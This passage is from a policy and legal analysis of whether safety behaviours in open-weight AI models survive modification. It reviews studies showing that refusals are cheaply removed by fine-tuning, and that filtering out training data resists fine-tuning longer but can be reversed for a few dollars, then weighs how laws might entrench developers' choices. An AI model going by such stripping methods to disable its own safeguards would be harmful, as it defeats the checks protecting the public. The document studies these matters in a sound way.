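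One of the hardened models used TAR. Its worst score was 0.12 lower than the ordinary version's, but its general knowledge score had fallen from about 45% to 18% before any attack. Hossain and colleagues also themselves applied seven published defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

Some defences worked against a deliberately weak attack with at most 64 steps and very little harmful data. One of them cut the harmfulness score of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence might help a hospital that fine-tunes a model on records containing a few bad examples, though it would not stop an attacker. Most of the models tested were small, with up to 8 billion weights, but early tests on models with 32 and 70 billion weights gave equally bad results.

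Casper and colleagues found the same gap between developers' claims and outside tests across the field. Papers that propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other researchers test these defences, the best one withstands only around several hundred training steps.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A likely reason for these failures is that training a finished model to refuse or "forget" mostly hides information that remains in the model. Leaving the relevant text out of the training data should avoid that problem.

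O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this at EleutherAI and the British government's AI Security Institute. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on the unfiltered text. For the others, the researchers removed about 8% of documents from the main phase of training because a keyword list had flagged them as possibly related to biological threats. In one version, a small language model rechecked the flagged documents in the final phase and restored the harmless ones. Screening took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

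The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. On one form of the biology test, they did no better than guessing. They resisted fine-tuning on relevant scientific text for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless text did not restore the missing knowledge, although it quickly undid one of the added safeguards.

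But a filtered model can still use information that somebody gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. Adding a safeguard after training helped, but no combination of safeguards they tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together.

Ten thousand steps also cost little. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such run costs about $50 and that an attacker could reverse the filter for less than $100. These estimates assume that the attacker already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues think data could be the main obstacle, since a relatively harmless set of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity material, with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to produce. Nobody has measured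 how much the need for data would slow an actual attacker.

Twelve people, seven of them at the AI Security Institute, wrote the protein study. They call protecting open-weight models an unsolved problem. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models that biologists use to study proteins. The filtered models became worse at predicting viral proteins but predicted others almost exactly as well as before. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost ability and cost about $80 for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, but even the largest model had only 3 billion weights.

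Newer methods remove knowledge more precisely. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the model matched an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the computing power.

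*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with active suppression. The researchers adjusted the weights at regular intervals during training to make the model worse at predicting medical text. Their model, which had about a billion weights, needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an ordinary one, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage grew from threefold in their smallest model to twentyfold in the billion-weight model, which is encouraging for larger models. Still, 2 million tokens is only about 1.5 million words, and medical text is easy to find.

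### Testing the worst case instead

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI assumed that someone would remove the model's safeguards and measured how dangerous it would be without them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated a skilled attacker with a computing budget of at least $1 million. They produced a version that refused almost nothing and was as capable as the original, then trained versions further in biology and cybersecurity.

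OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its "High" danger level. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a biological-risk nonprofit, it did about as well as o3. The altered model was slightly more capable in biology than the open-weight models already available, and OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little danger. The company had not given those other models the same extra training, so it may have overstated how much gpt-oss added.

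OpenAI had also roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training, but gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a comparable model without that reduction. Mild filtering may therefore achieve very little, although the much stricter filter in *Deep Ignorance* worked.

This kind of test suits SB 1047's release ban and the EU's Code of Practice, which both concern the danger that remains after modification. But OpenAI's case for release depended on the model being too weak to add much danger, not on durable safeguards, and the same test would count against releasing a more capable model. Comparison with other open-weight models is also a weak long-term standard, because each release makes the next one easier to justify.

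### Which developers use durable safeguards?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, compared eight developers in November 2025. It found no tamper-resistant safeguards on the weights released by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. It listed no released weights for Anthropic, the eighth company.

Casper and colleagues reviewed the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025. Six mentioned screening training data for safety, though some of that screening applied only to later stages of training. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, and only OpenAI reported testing what happened after tampering. Companies may do more than they report, but a regulator could not have told from these reports whether any safeguard would survive modification.

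Data filtering is thus the only safeguard in common use that might survive modification, and its strength is mostly unknown. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed developers' public statements in 2025 and found none that explained precisely what the company had removed or how it had checked the result. Makers of specialised biology models are more open about their filtering. The developers of two of these models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left many viral genomes or proteins out of the training data.

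### Which of Larch's behaviours could last?

Filtering training data is much less effective at preventing toxic behaviour than at keeping dangerous scientific knowledge out of a model. O'Brien and colleagues point to two earlier projects in which researchers filtered out toxic or otherwise harmful text. The resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into harmful behaviour than unfiltered ones.

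O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because a developer can remove precise facts, such as a laboratory procedure, by filtering out the small share of documents that contain them. A model can be rude or go along with a harmful request without any special facts. This explanation is still a hypothesis, but it fits the wider evidence. Casper and colleagues conclude that the effects of filtering last better for whole fields of science than for simple tendencies or very narrow scientific topics.

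Only one of Larch's three trained behaviours, the refusal to help with nerve agents, has an obvious durable alternative. The developer could leave the relevant chemistry out of the training data. A hobbyist could still remove the refusal, but the altered copy would contain less information about nerve agents.

Larch's refusal to write explicit fiction is harder to protect, because a model trained on ordinary fiction and human anatomy has already learned most of what it needs to write it. Its balanced answers on abortion are harder still to protect, because Larch must learn the competing positions to describe them, and anyone with the weights can train it to favour one.

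Marking a model's output also doesn't rely on keeping knowledge out of the model. Casper and colleagues cite evaluations in which common changes, such as fine-tuning or compressing a model, made the marks in its output undetectable. So California could hardly have required image models to keep marking their output after any modification, and SB 1047's traceability duty would have faced the same problem.

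The safeguards that developers can make most durable today concern specialised technical knowledge, while a model's manners and political balance remain easy to change. This is partly reassuring for people who worry about companies' private values becoming law.

However, the methods work on harmless subjects as well as dangerous ones. Rathi and Radford removed medicine, a subject most people would want a model to know. A company could use the same technique to leave out information about abortion drugs, or a government could demand that models know nothing about a massacre. Users might also notice such gaps less easily than refusals, which make it obvious that the model is withholding something.

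### Can one safeguard last while the others stay easy to change?

Several experiments suggest that developers can remove one subject without much damage to others, though the side effects are greatest in neighbouring fields. Glarou and Jaggi found that their largest model's error in predicting correct answers was higher than an ordinary model's by 4.09 for medicine, 0.59 for biology and 0.16 for general subjects. A nerve-agent filter might similarly make Larch a slightly worse chemistry tutor.

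The developer can also still control how the model handles a subject that was filtered out. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. Larch's developer could therefore filter out the chemistry and still train Larch to refuse nerve-agent requests instead of making up an answer.

It matters just as much whether people can still change the rest of the model's behavior. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned their TAR models on economics and raised their economics scores by four to five points without restoring much hazardous knowledge. This result and the *Deep Ignorance* tests on harmless text suggest that a novelist could teach a filtered Larch to write sex scenes without also teaching it to make nerve agents.

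Developers could also let a model learn dangerous material but confine it to particular weights. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes methods that do this during training, so that the developer can later delete those weights. Maiwald and colleagues point out that the developer would then have two versions of the model. It could publish the one without the dangerous knowledge and offer the other only to trusted users, such as vetted laboratories.

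None of these experiments tested a model with one durable refusal and several removable ones. In the TAR experiment on refusals, researchers tried to protect refusals of harmful requests as a group, with little success. The evidence for separating safeguards is therefore good for knowledge but almost absent for refusals. It may also be weak for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question.

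### What a survival duty would mean for releasing weights

If a law required safeguards to withstand 500 steps of fine-tuning, TAR might meet the requirement for restricting hazardous knowledge, but it would make the model noticeably less useful. In one study, filtering the training data withstood 10,000 steps for one subject. No method has kept a model refusing harmful requests through even 500 steps without a serious loss of ability.

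A standard expressed in money would be harder to meet. The hobbyist in the earlier examples spent $5,000 on computing, which would pay for about 100 fine-tuning runs like those in *Deep Ignorance*. Larger models would be better protected, because training a model with 100 times as many weights on the same text costs roughly 100 times as much. One run might then use up the hobbyist's whole budget. But nobody has published a fine-tuning test on a filtered model as large as those SB 1047 covered.

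If no available method meets the standard, the duty becomes a limit on publishing weights. A duty based strictly on durability would forbid the developer from publishing Larch even if worst-case tests showed that an altered copy added no meaningful danger, though the ban would not make the public safer. A duty based on risk, like the one in the EU's Code, would allow publication in that case.

A legal duty to make safeguards survive modification would favour companies that keep their models closed, because they can screen customers' fine-tuning data and withdraw a fine-tuned model that turns out to be unsafe.

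The timing of the duty matters too, because a developer has to filter the data before training. If it finds out only after training that Larch has too much dangerous knowledge, it may have to repeat a training run that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A law that first applies at release would therefore come too late for filtering, the most promising method. SB 1047 would at least have required developers to have a safety protocol before they began training.

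A duty of reasonable care is more flexible and could become more demanding as methods improve. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that developers may breach this duty under existing law if malicious people can easily adapt their models to cause critical harm. They do not predict that courts will require TAR, and a developer could now defend not using it by pointing to the loss of ability and the later test results.

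Not filtering at all would be harder to justify, since filtering in *Deep Ignorance* was cheap and did no measurable harm to unrelated abilities. A company that published an unfiltered model in 2024 could argue that no good method was available, but a company that starts training one now, knowing it will publish the weights, would have to explain why it didn't filter. It could still argue that the evidence comes from small models, or that a filter would have removed knowledge that doctors and chemists need.

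## By what routes could a developer's own choices acquire the force of law?

SB 1047, SB 53, the EU's Code of Practice and the California AI Transparency Act would not directly penalise a developer if a novelist taught Larch to write sex scenes. The first three concern catastrophes or similarly large risks, and the fourth concerns one safeguard that the legislature specified. A developer's own choices could still acquire legal force indirectly. The most realistic case is a choice about how far to extend a refusal that almost everyone supports, such as how much ordinary chemistry a model should withhold to avoid helping someone make a nerve agent.

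### What the claim requires

A legal duty to make safeguards survive modification in effect turns a developer's own value choice into law when penalties protect a safeguard that no public body chose. For example, a rule covering all "safeguards" would give legal force to Larch's refusal to write explicit fiction.

The penalties would fall on the developer. A novelist who tried to fine-tune Larch might find that fine-tuning no longer worked. It may seem odd to call that restriction a law, since the attempt would be legal.

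The legal scholar Lessig argues in *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* that software regulates people whether or not the government does. For example, a website that admits only adults could let visitors prove their age and reveal nothing else, or it could also disclose their names and addresses. The people who write the software decide how much privacy visitors have, and for Lessig the only open question is "whether we collectively will have a role in their choice".

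By this standard, today's open-weight models regulate their users weakly, because anyone with modest skills can change them. A durable safeguard would turn a developer's default into a limit on users, and a legal duty to make safeguards survive modification would give that limit the state's backing. Copyright law's protection of digital locks is a precedent. *Law Regulating Code Regulating Law* (Lessig, 2003) describes e-book software that can stop readers from copying a few pages by printing them, even though copyright law would let them, and a 1998 statute that forbids bypassing such controls.

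### Reasonable care and the habits of competitors

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would mostly have required reasonable care, and courts often judge care partly by what others in the same business do. Under section 22606(b)(3), a court would have considered whether a developer's safety protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of developers of comparably powerful models. Section 22603(i) would also have required developers to consider industry best practices and guidance from government bodies and reputable standard-setting organisations.

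Suppose Larch's model answers students' questions about how certain pesticides attack the nervous system. The pesticides are chemically related to nerve agents, but doctors who treat farm workers need to understand them. Three competitors train their models to refuse such questions. No legislature has decided whether pesticide toxicology is too dangerous for students. Yet after an attack, the attorney general could cite the competitors' refusals as evidence that Larch's protections were inferior. Very few companies train models this large, so "industry practice" might mean the choices of three or four firms.

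Larch's developer would have two defences. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which covers most textbook toxicology. Section 22606(b) also made the comparison with competitors "relevant but not conclusive", as American negligence law has long done.

The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932. According to the opinion in Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper, 60 F.2d 737 (2d Cir. 1932)*, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928 when a gale struck, and each tug lost a barge. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their masters missed a forecast that would have persuaded them to take shelter. Only one coastal towing line supplied its tugs with radios, while other tug owners left that to their crews.

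The court nevertheless held the tugs liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new device. An industry, he wrote, "never may set its own tests, however persuasive be its usages". Courts later applied the idea beyond shipping. One of the citing decisions in Go Syfert's list refers to a 1974 Washington case that found eye doctors negligent for not giving a glaucoma test, although their profession did not consider it routine for patients under 40.

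*The T.J. Hooper* helps Larch's developer because it leaves the final decision to a court. If competitors refuse pesticide questions mainly to avoid bad publicity, a judge can disregard their example. But Hand also relied on the one towing line that had supplied radios. He reasoned that when some companies had thought a device necessary, the court could at least say that they were right and the others "too slack". A single very cautious AI company could raise expectations for all its competitors in the same way.

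The analogy is limited because a refusal withholds useful information from somebody, and a judge would have to decide how much that matters. Hand had little to weigh against the radio, which was cheap and took nothing away from anyone.

The legal rule on industry custom is well established, but applying it against an AI developer whose model answers too much is conjecture. SB 1047 never took effect, and no court has ruled on how cautious a model's refusals must be. Under the bill, competitors' choices would have mattered only for preventing critical harm. If every other company refused to write explicit fiction, that would not be evidence of whether Larch's developer had taken reasonable care against mass casualties.

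### Plans that the company writes itself

SB 53 gives a company's own words legal force more directly. Section 22757.12(a) requires a large developer to write a safety framework and comply with it, and section 22757.15 sets the penalty for breaking it. The California Legislature found, in passing the law, that the major developers had already voluntarily made such frameworks an industry best practice. The law made the practice a duty but left most of the frameworks' content to the companies.

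The criminologist Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, set out the theory behind laws of this kind. Governments cannot afford enough inspectors, he argued, and companies know their own operations better. At one Australian drug plant he visited, the parent company sent about three inspectors for more than a week twice a year, while the government sent one inspector for one day. But a company that can regulate itself well may not want to. Braithwaite's model tries to use the company's knowledge without trusting its motives:

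1. The government orders each company to write rules suited to its own circumstances.
2. A public agency approves the rules or sends them back as too weak, after citizens' groups have had a chance to comment.
3. The company's own inspectors enforce the rules, and their director must tell the agency if management overrules them.
4. The government audits the inspectors, and the law punishes violations of the approved rules.

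The agency may approve only rules that meet the legislature's minimum standards. Ayres and Braithwaite included a revised and expanded version of the article in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. A chapter in *Regulatory Theory* credits the original article with giving businesses a significant role while keeping the state central in setting norms, monitoring and enforcement.

Parts of the model already existed when Braithwaite wrote. American coal companies wrote plans for supporting their mine roofs, and federal officials approved them. After a roof fall killed a miner at the Vanhoose Coal Company, a court sentenced a mine official to 60 days in prison for not following the approved plan. Braithwaite knew of no other executive who had gone to prison for breaking rules that a company had written and the government had approved.

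SB 53 omits the second step. No official has to approve a developer's framework, and the public has no formal chance to comment before it takes effect. Braithwaite's closest example is the federal rule on oil spills. Companies wrote their own prevention plans, and departing from a plan could cost $5,000 a day, but the Environmental Protection Agency reviewed a plan only after a spill. Companies still had to follow the agency's guidelines and have an engineer certify the plan. SB 53 lists ten topics a framework must cover but requires no such certificate.

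The missing step weakens Braithwaite's answer to an important objection. Louis Brandeis, later a Supreme Court justice, had warned of "industrial absolutism", in which large corporations would govern people without the checks that apply to governments. Braithwaite replied that companies already made and enforced internal rules, and that his model would subject those rules to an elected government's veto, which SB 53 does not provide.

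Suppose Larch's developer says in its framework that its models will refuse all questions about nerve-attacking pesticides. If the company then releases a model that answers them, the attorney general can seek a penalty, even though no legislator considered pesticides. The company might be liable even if the answers were harmless. In one of Braithwaite's examples, a court upheld penalties against Chrysler for building cars that did not match the specifications in its emissions certificate, although Chrysler argued that the cars still met federal limits.

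This enforces a private choice, but only mildly, because the developer can still revise its framework and the framework binds nobody else. A student who fine-tunes Larch to discuss pesticides has no duty to the state under it. If the developer added its fiction refusal to the same document, a court would probably not enforce that part, because SB 53 defines a framework as protocols for catastrophic risks.

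SB 1047 would have held companies more tightly to their own plans. Section 22603(a)(4) required a developer to ensure that its protocol was "implemented as written", and another clause required the protocol to be detailed enough for an outsider to check compliance. From 2026, developers would also have needed an annual independent audit.

Penalties for breaking a plan also encourage companies to promise less. Braithwaite accepted that companies would try to write rules that helped them evade the spirit of the law, and said there could be "no satisfactory answer" to this criticism except that they exploit every other system too. A developer's lawyers are therefore more likely to remove a specific promise about pesticides than to add one about fiction. SB 53 plainly allows penalties for breaking a framework. The idea that companies will use their frameworks to entrench contested values is conjecture,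 and their incentives mostly discourage it.

### Codes and standards as proof of compliance

A private choice can spread further when a whole industry uses the same document to show compliance with the law. Following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice is often the easiest way to satisfy the Commission, so the decisions of the code's drafters become the default even for companies that never agreed to them.

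A standard would have greater legal effect if it created a presumption that developers that met it had also met the law, unless someone showed otherwise. Formal European standards can do this under the AI Act. Suppose such a standard included a test set of forbidden chemistry questions, some of them about pesticides. A developer that thought students should get answers to the pesticide questions could still depart from the standard, but it would have to defend that choice without the presumption.

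A stronger example comes from American law, where the federal statute on food, drugs and cosmetics defines adulterated and misbranded drugs by reference to standards in the *United States Pharmacopeia*, which a private organisation publishes (Stark, 2018). Violating those standards can be a crime. Stark argues that the arrangement is unconstitutional because Congress gave the organisation no "intelligible principle" to guide or limit its decisions. Defenders of the arrangement rely on precedent and practical necessity.

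The relevant constitutional rule is the private nondelegation doctrine. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026), the federal government may enlist private help, but it may not give a private actor unsupervised governmental authority. The Supreme Court's best-known decision against such a delegation is *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). Braithwaite, who discusses the case as a possible obstacle to his own proposal, explains that the court struck down a law that let coal producers set prices and fix miners' wages and working conditions. He adds that much of the hostility to private delegation comes from concern about letting companies regulate their competitors.

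A more recent case shows how much private help the government may accept. In June 2025, the court voted six to three to uphold a federal telecommunications fund that a private company helped to run. According to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research* (2025), the court held that the commission had kept all the decision-making authority and used the company only for non-binding advice.

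Volokh (2024) doubts that a separate doctrine against private delegation exists, calling it "elusive, if not nonexistent". He separates three objections that people often conflate: that Congress may not give away a particular power, that the recipient may not exercise it, and that using the power would be unjust to someone. In his view, none of them rules out private delegation as such.

SB 1047's clause on best practices would probably have survived on any of these views, because developers only had to "consider" what industry did and a court would have made the final decision. SB 53 also differs from the coal law, because each company writes rules for itself, not its competitors. A statute that automatically bound every developer to a private body's list of forbidden questions would be much more vulnerable, especially if the companies on that body could burden a smaller rival.

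These federal limits apply to federal power, while SB 1047 and SB 53 are state measures. States have their own doctrines. Postell (2023) describes the conventional nondelegation doctrine as moribund in most states, though he treats private delegation and the adoption of outside standards separately. American constitutional law does not bind the EU.

SB 53 shows one way a legislature can keep control over outside rules that it accepts as compliance. California's emergency services office may designate a federal law or guidance document on reporting safety incidents, and a developer that declares its intent to follow it counts as complying with the state's reporting rules. The federal requirements must be at least substantially equivalent to California's, and the office must revoke the designation if that changes. The arrangement covers reporting, not refusals, but a legislature could use the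 same design for a technical standard on durable safeguards.

Private standards can acquire legal force, as the drug example shows. The claim that an AI standard would include contested values, such as a view of explicit fiction, is conjecture. A ruling that a delegation is constitutional would not settle whether the public had any real say in the standard's content, which depends on who was consulted.

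### Protecting more than the law asks

A developer that is unsure how much protection the law requires may add more to be safe. SB 1047 left much unclear, with terms such as "appropriate safeguards" and "unreasonable risk". It would have penalized developers whose models gave too much dangerous help, but not those whose models refused harmless requests.

With Larch, the easiest way to be safe might be to remove every training document that mentions nerve-attacking chemicals, including medical articles on pesticide poisoning. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, separating harmless documents from dangerous ones took an extra step after the keyword search. A company that worried only about liability could skip that step. The published model would then contain little information about pesticide poisoning, and a clinic would have to supply the missing material itself.

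Companies do sometimes exceed legal requirements. One drug company told Braithwaite that it had rejected a slightly too strong batch to teach employees to follow specifications exactly, even though the regulator would probably not have noticed the excess. But the drug company paid for the wasted batch itself, whereas an AI developer that filters too much passes much of the burden on to users.

Other pressures work in the opposite direction. Customers dislike a model that refuses reasonable questions, and competitors can advertise one that answers them. Braithwaite also cites Viscusi and Zeckhauser's economic argument that when a standard becomes stricter, companies that comply do better, but more companies risk the penalty. An AI developer facing a stricter standard might therefore neglect its safeguards instead of strengthening them. There is little experience from which to judge which effect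 would be larger.

A developer can abandon extra caution without penalty, so that caution alone is not de facto law. It can become closer to law if courts compare companies. Suppose three developers remove pesticide toxicology from their models for fear of liability. A fourth that keeps it now looks careless by comparison, and its lawyers may advise removing it too. This can happen without any of the companies, or any public body, deciding that students should not learn about pesticides from a model.

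A court could stop this by asking whether the extra filtering reduced the danger, as Hand asked whether radios would have helped the tugs. But few such cases would reach a court, because a developer that filters too much has committed no violation, so the attorney general has no reason to sue.

### Safeguards that come as a bundle

The remaining possibility depends more on engineering than on legal wording. If a developer can make Larch's nerve-agent refusal durable only by making all of its refusals durable, a law about weapons would also preserve the refusal to write explicit fiction. The novelist could not remove that refusal, even though legislators had never discussed fiction.

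The developer might also be unable to remove the fiction refusal. If relaxing it made the nerve-agent refusal easier to defeat, a developer that released a version of Larch for novelists could breach its duty to guard against critical harm. The fiction refusal would then have legal penalties behind it in practice, so this is the indirect route closest to de facto law. Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 required developers to keep a model's other behaviours easy to change.

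This is still a hypothesis, since no existing method makes refusals durable and researchers have barely tested whether one refusal can last without the others. People who alter models usually remove good and bad refusals together, but this shows only that refusals are easy to remove as a group, not that a developer who strengthened one would have to strengthen the rest.

Larch's balanced answers on abortion are even less certain to survive fine-tuning, because they are not refusals and a method that strengthened refusals might not protect them. A cruder method that made all of Larch's trained behaviour resistant to fine-tuning would preserve them, but it would also make the model much less useful to a hospital that wanted to adapt it.

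If researchers learn to make refusals durable before they learn to separate them from one another, a survival duty could force developers to either preserve all of them or keep the weights private. This problem may never arise if separation comes first, or if developers continue to rely on filtering out dangerous knowledge.

### Larch's three behaviours under four laws

The table shows which of Larch's behaviours each law would require the developer to preserve in copies that other people modify. It assumes that Larch and its developer are large enough for every law to apply, that Larch can also make images, and that the developer has signed the EU's Code. It covers only what the texts require, not extra caution or technical side effects.

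| Law or code | Refusal to help with nerve agents | Refusal to write explicit fiction | Balanced answers on abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | In effect yes, although the developer could use another protection instead | No | No |
| SB 53 | Only as far as the developer's own framework promises it | No, and probably not even if the framework mentioned it | No, for the same reason |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if Larch would pose an unacceptable risk without it and has no other adequate protection | No | Probably not, unless the developer or the AI Office treated one-sided answers as a systemic risk |
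| California AI Transparency Act | No | No | No |

The Transparency Act has a row of noes because it concerns only the hidden mark in images, video and audio.

### Does naming catastrophes answer the objection?

Defenders of these laws can point to the columns for fiction and abortion. Lawmakers named a few catastrophes that almost everyone wants to prevent, and left people free to change everything else. On this view, SB 1047 would enforce the public's decision to require safeguards, not a company's values, much as a fire code requires a fire door but lets the architect choose the kind.

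This strong reply defeats much of the case against the actual texts. A court comparing Larch's developer with its competitors would have looked at protection against critical harm, so their views on fiction would have been irrelevant. A promise about fiction in an SB 53 framework would fall outside the law's definition of a framework. SB 1047's catch-all for harms of comparable severity does not help critics much either, because no sex scene is nearly as harmful as a chemical attack.

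The reply is a little weaker for the EU's Code, because its open-ended list of systemic risks can include risks to democratic processes. A developer could sincerely classify political balance as a safeguard against such a risk. The AI Office can challenge that classification, but it has less reason to object to a company promising too much than to one promising too little.

The reply does not answer the objections about excessive caution and bundled safeguards. A precise list of catastrophes in the statute should make excessive caution less common, but a nervous developer may still filter out more than the law requires. If a model's refusals prove inseparable, a duty to preserve its refusal to help with nerve agents will also preserve its other refusals, whatever the statute says about them. Both objections depend on facts that nobody has yet established, so they are better reasons to draft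 carefully and monitor the results than to reject survival duties altogether.

The reply also leaves open how far the approved refusal should extend. Refusing to help with chemical weapons is a public choice, but it does not settle whether to answer a student's question about pesticides, a doctor's question about antidotes or a historian's question about how an earlier attack failed. Experts can estimate how much a given answer would help an attacker, but deciding how much education and medical help to give up for a small reduction in risk requires a value judgment.

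Companies make similar judgements under many safety laws. Coal companies decided how to support their mine roofs, and few people would call that a threat to self-government. But a roof plan does not determine what people can learn or discuss, and miners could object to it before officials approved it. Braithwaite reports that their protests sometimes made the federal agency reverse its approval. A student who thinks Larch refuses too much chemistry has no comparable procedure under SB 53, and could not easily fine-tune away a gap in Larch's knowledge that the developer had made durable.

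## How much public deliberation has there been over what the safeguards contain?

Legislators in California and experts appointed by the European Commission argued in public about which harms AI safeguards should prevent, but said far less about what a model should refuse in order to prevent those harms. AI companies mostly decide what their models should refuse, and have only occasionally asked the public.

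The question of how much the public has deliberated therefore needs separate answers for the harms a law lists and the behaviour a company trains into its model. SB 1047, for instance, named mass-casualty chemical attacks but left Larch's developer to decide whether the model should answer a student's question about pesticides.

### What legislators debated about SB 1047

Senator Wiener published an outline of the bill in September 2023, months before introducing it, hoping for early comments. He later told a committee that few had arrived and that heavy feedback began only in the spring of 2024. By June the Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1. A June committee analysis from the California State Legislature listed 39 supporters and 19 opponents. The supporters were mainly AI safety groups and small technology companies, but they also included a large trade union and the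 Latino Community Foundation. Nearly all the opponents were trade associations. Two digital rights groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy, offered to support the bill if it was changed.

The Assembly's privacy committee heard the bill on 18 June. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), each side had two witnesses, who could speak for two minutes each before members asked questions. Other speakers could give only their name, organisation and position. The committee had just rewritten much of the bill, and the committee's vice chair and the California Chamber of Commerce's witness said they needed more time to study the changes.

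The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said that nobody had complained to her directly about the definition of critical harm. The Chamber's witness objected instead to the size thresholds, the shutdown requirement and developers' liability for what other people did with their models. Wiener thought the opposition "really boils down to the liability piece".

The list of harms received some written scrutiny. The California State Legislature's analysis for an April Senate hearing reports that the Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, asked Wiener to broaden the list by dropping the $500 million damage threshold for cyberattacks and autonomous crimes, and by counting property damage from chemical and other such weapons. The final bill made neither change.

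In June, the Assembly committee worried about a clause that counted a harm only if it would have been much harder to cause without the model. The committee pointed out that the bill might not have covered a robot that stabbed people, because its creator could have used a knife instead. It replaced the clause with an exclusion for information that was already public. This change was close to the pesticide question, since it concerned how freely a model may repeat what is in a textbook. But it determined only which harms counted under the law, so a developer could still train its model to refuse textbook chemistry.

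The founder of a San Diego weather company came closest to starting a debate about refusals at the hearing, saying that an arsonist could use the same forecasts that help farmers save water to learn which day would be driest. Nobody asked which forecasts a model should withhold. One member asked what safety testing involved, and Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that it took a few weeks and cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and a few million. They did not discuss which answers would make a model fail.

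Wiener had left this open on purpose. The March version required developers to follow industry best practices and standards but did not name them, because he thought it was too early to specify the right ones. The opposing coalition called this unworkable, and the Senate committee's staff agreed that the wording was arguably too vague. They worried that companies would not know what the law required, not that companies would be making decisions that belonged to the public.

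The last round of changes, in August, dealt mostly with enforcement. Tech Policy Press describes them as following "industry engagement" and says they included removing criminal penalties for perjury and dropping a proposed new regulator. Wiener said he had worked all year with open-source advocates, Anthropic and others, CIO Dive reported. The California Chamber of Commerce still opposed the bill, telling Assembly members in its *Floor Alert* (2024) that no amount of clarification could fix it and that a national approach would be better.

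### A board that would have filled in the details

The final text of *SB 1047* left some of the remaining decisions to public officials. Each year a state agency would have updated the computing thresholds, set rules for auditors and issued guidance on preventing critical harm. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve these before they took effect.

The governor would have appointed five members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of infrastructure. The Assembly's speaker would have chosen two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee two people with no specified background. Members could not have had a financial interest in a company the board regulated, so the industry seat could not have gone to someone with shares in a major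 AI developer.

This would have given people who modify open models a formal say, though mainly over which models the law covered. The agency had to take account of input from academics, industry, government and the open-source community when it changed the thresholds or wrote the audit rules. The clause on guidance, which came closest to addressing what safeguards contain, had no such requirement. The guidance only had to be consistent with that of two federal bodies, and developers only had to consider it.

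If the agency had drafted guidance on chemistry questions, the board's weapons expert could have explained which answers would help an attacker. No member was required to represent students or clinics that treat pesticide poisoning, although the Senate committee could have given one of its seats to a doctor.

SB 53 has no such board. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) says the state's technology department will recommend updates to the law every year, based partly on "multistakeholder input". That gives the public a way to argue about the statute, but not about the safety frameworks that companies write under it.

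### Who shaped the EU's Code of Practice?

Far more people took part in drafting the EU's Code. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write it. *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2024) reports that nearly 1,000 people attended the opening online meeting that September. Nearly 1,400 participated in the first round of drafting, according to *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for members of the European Parliament. The experts wrote four drafts in less than a year.

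Most participants had a small part in the discussion. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* explains that they could send questions and comments through online forms, or ask to speak at a meeting, where the organisers preselected ten speakers. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* confirms that the companies whose models the Code would govern also had separate workshops. After the third draft drew heavy criticism in March 2025, drafting paused, and these companies were consulted again before the final version appeared in July.

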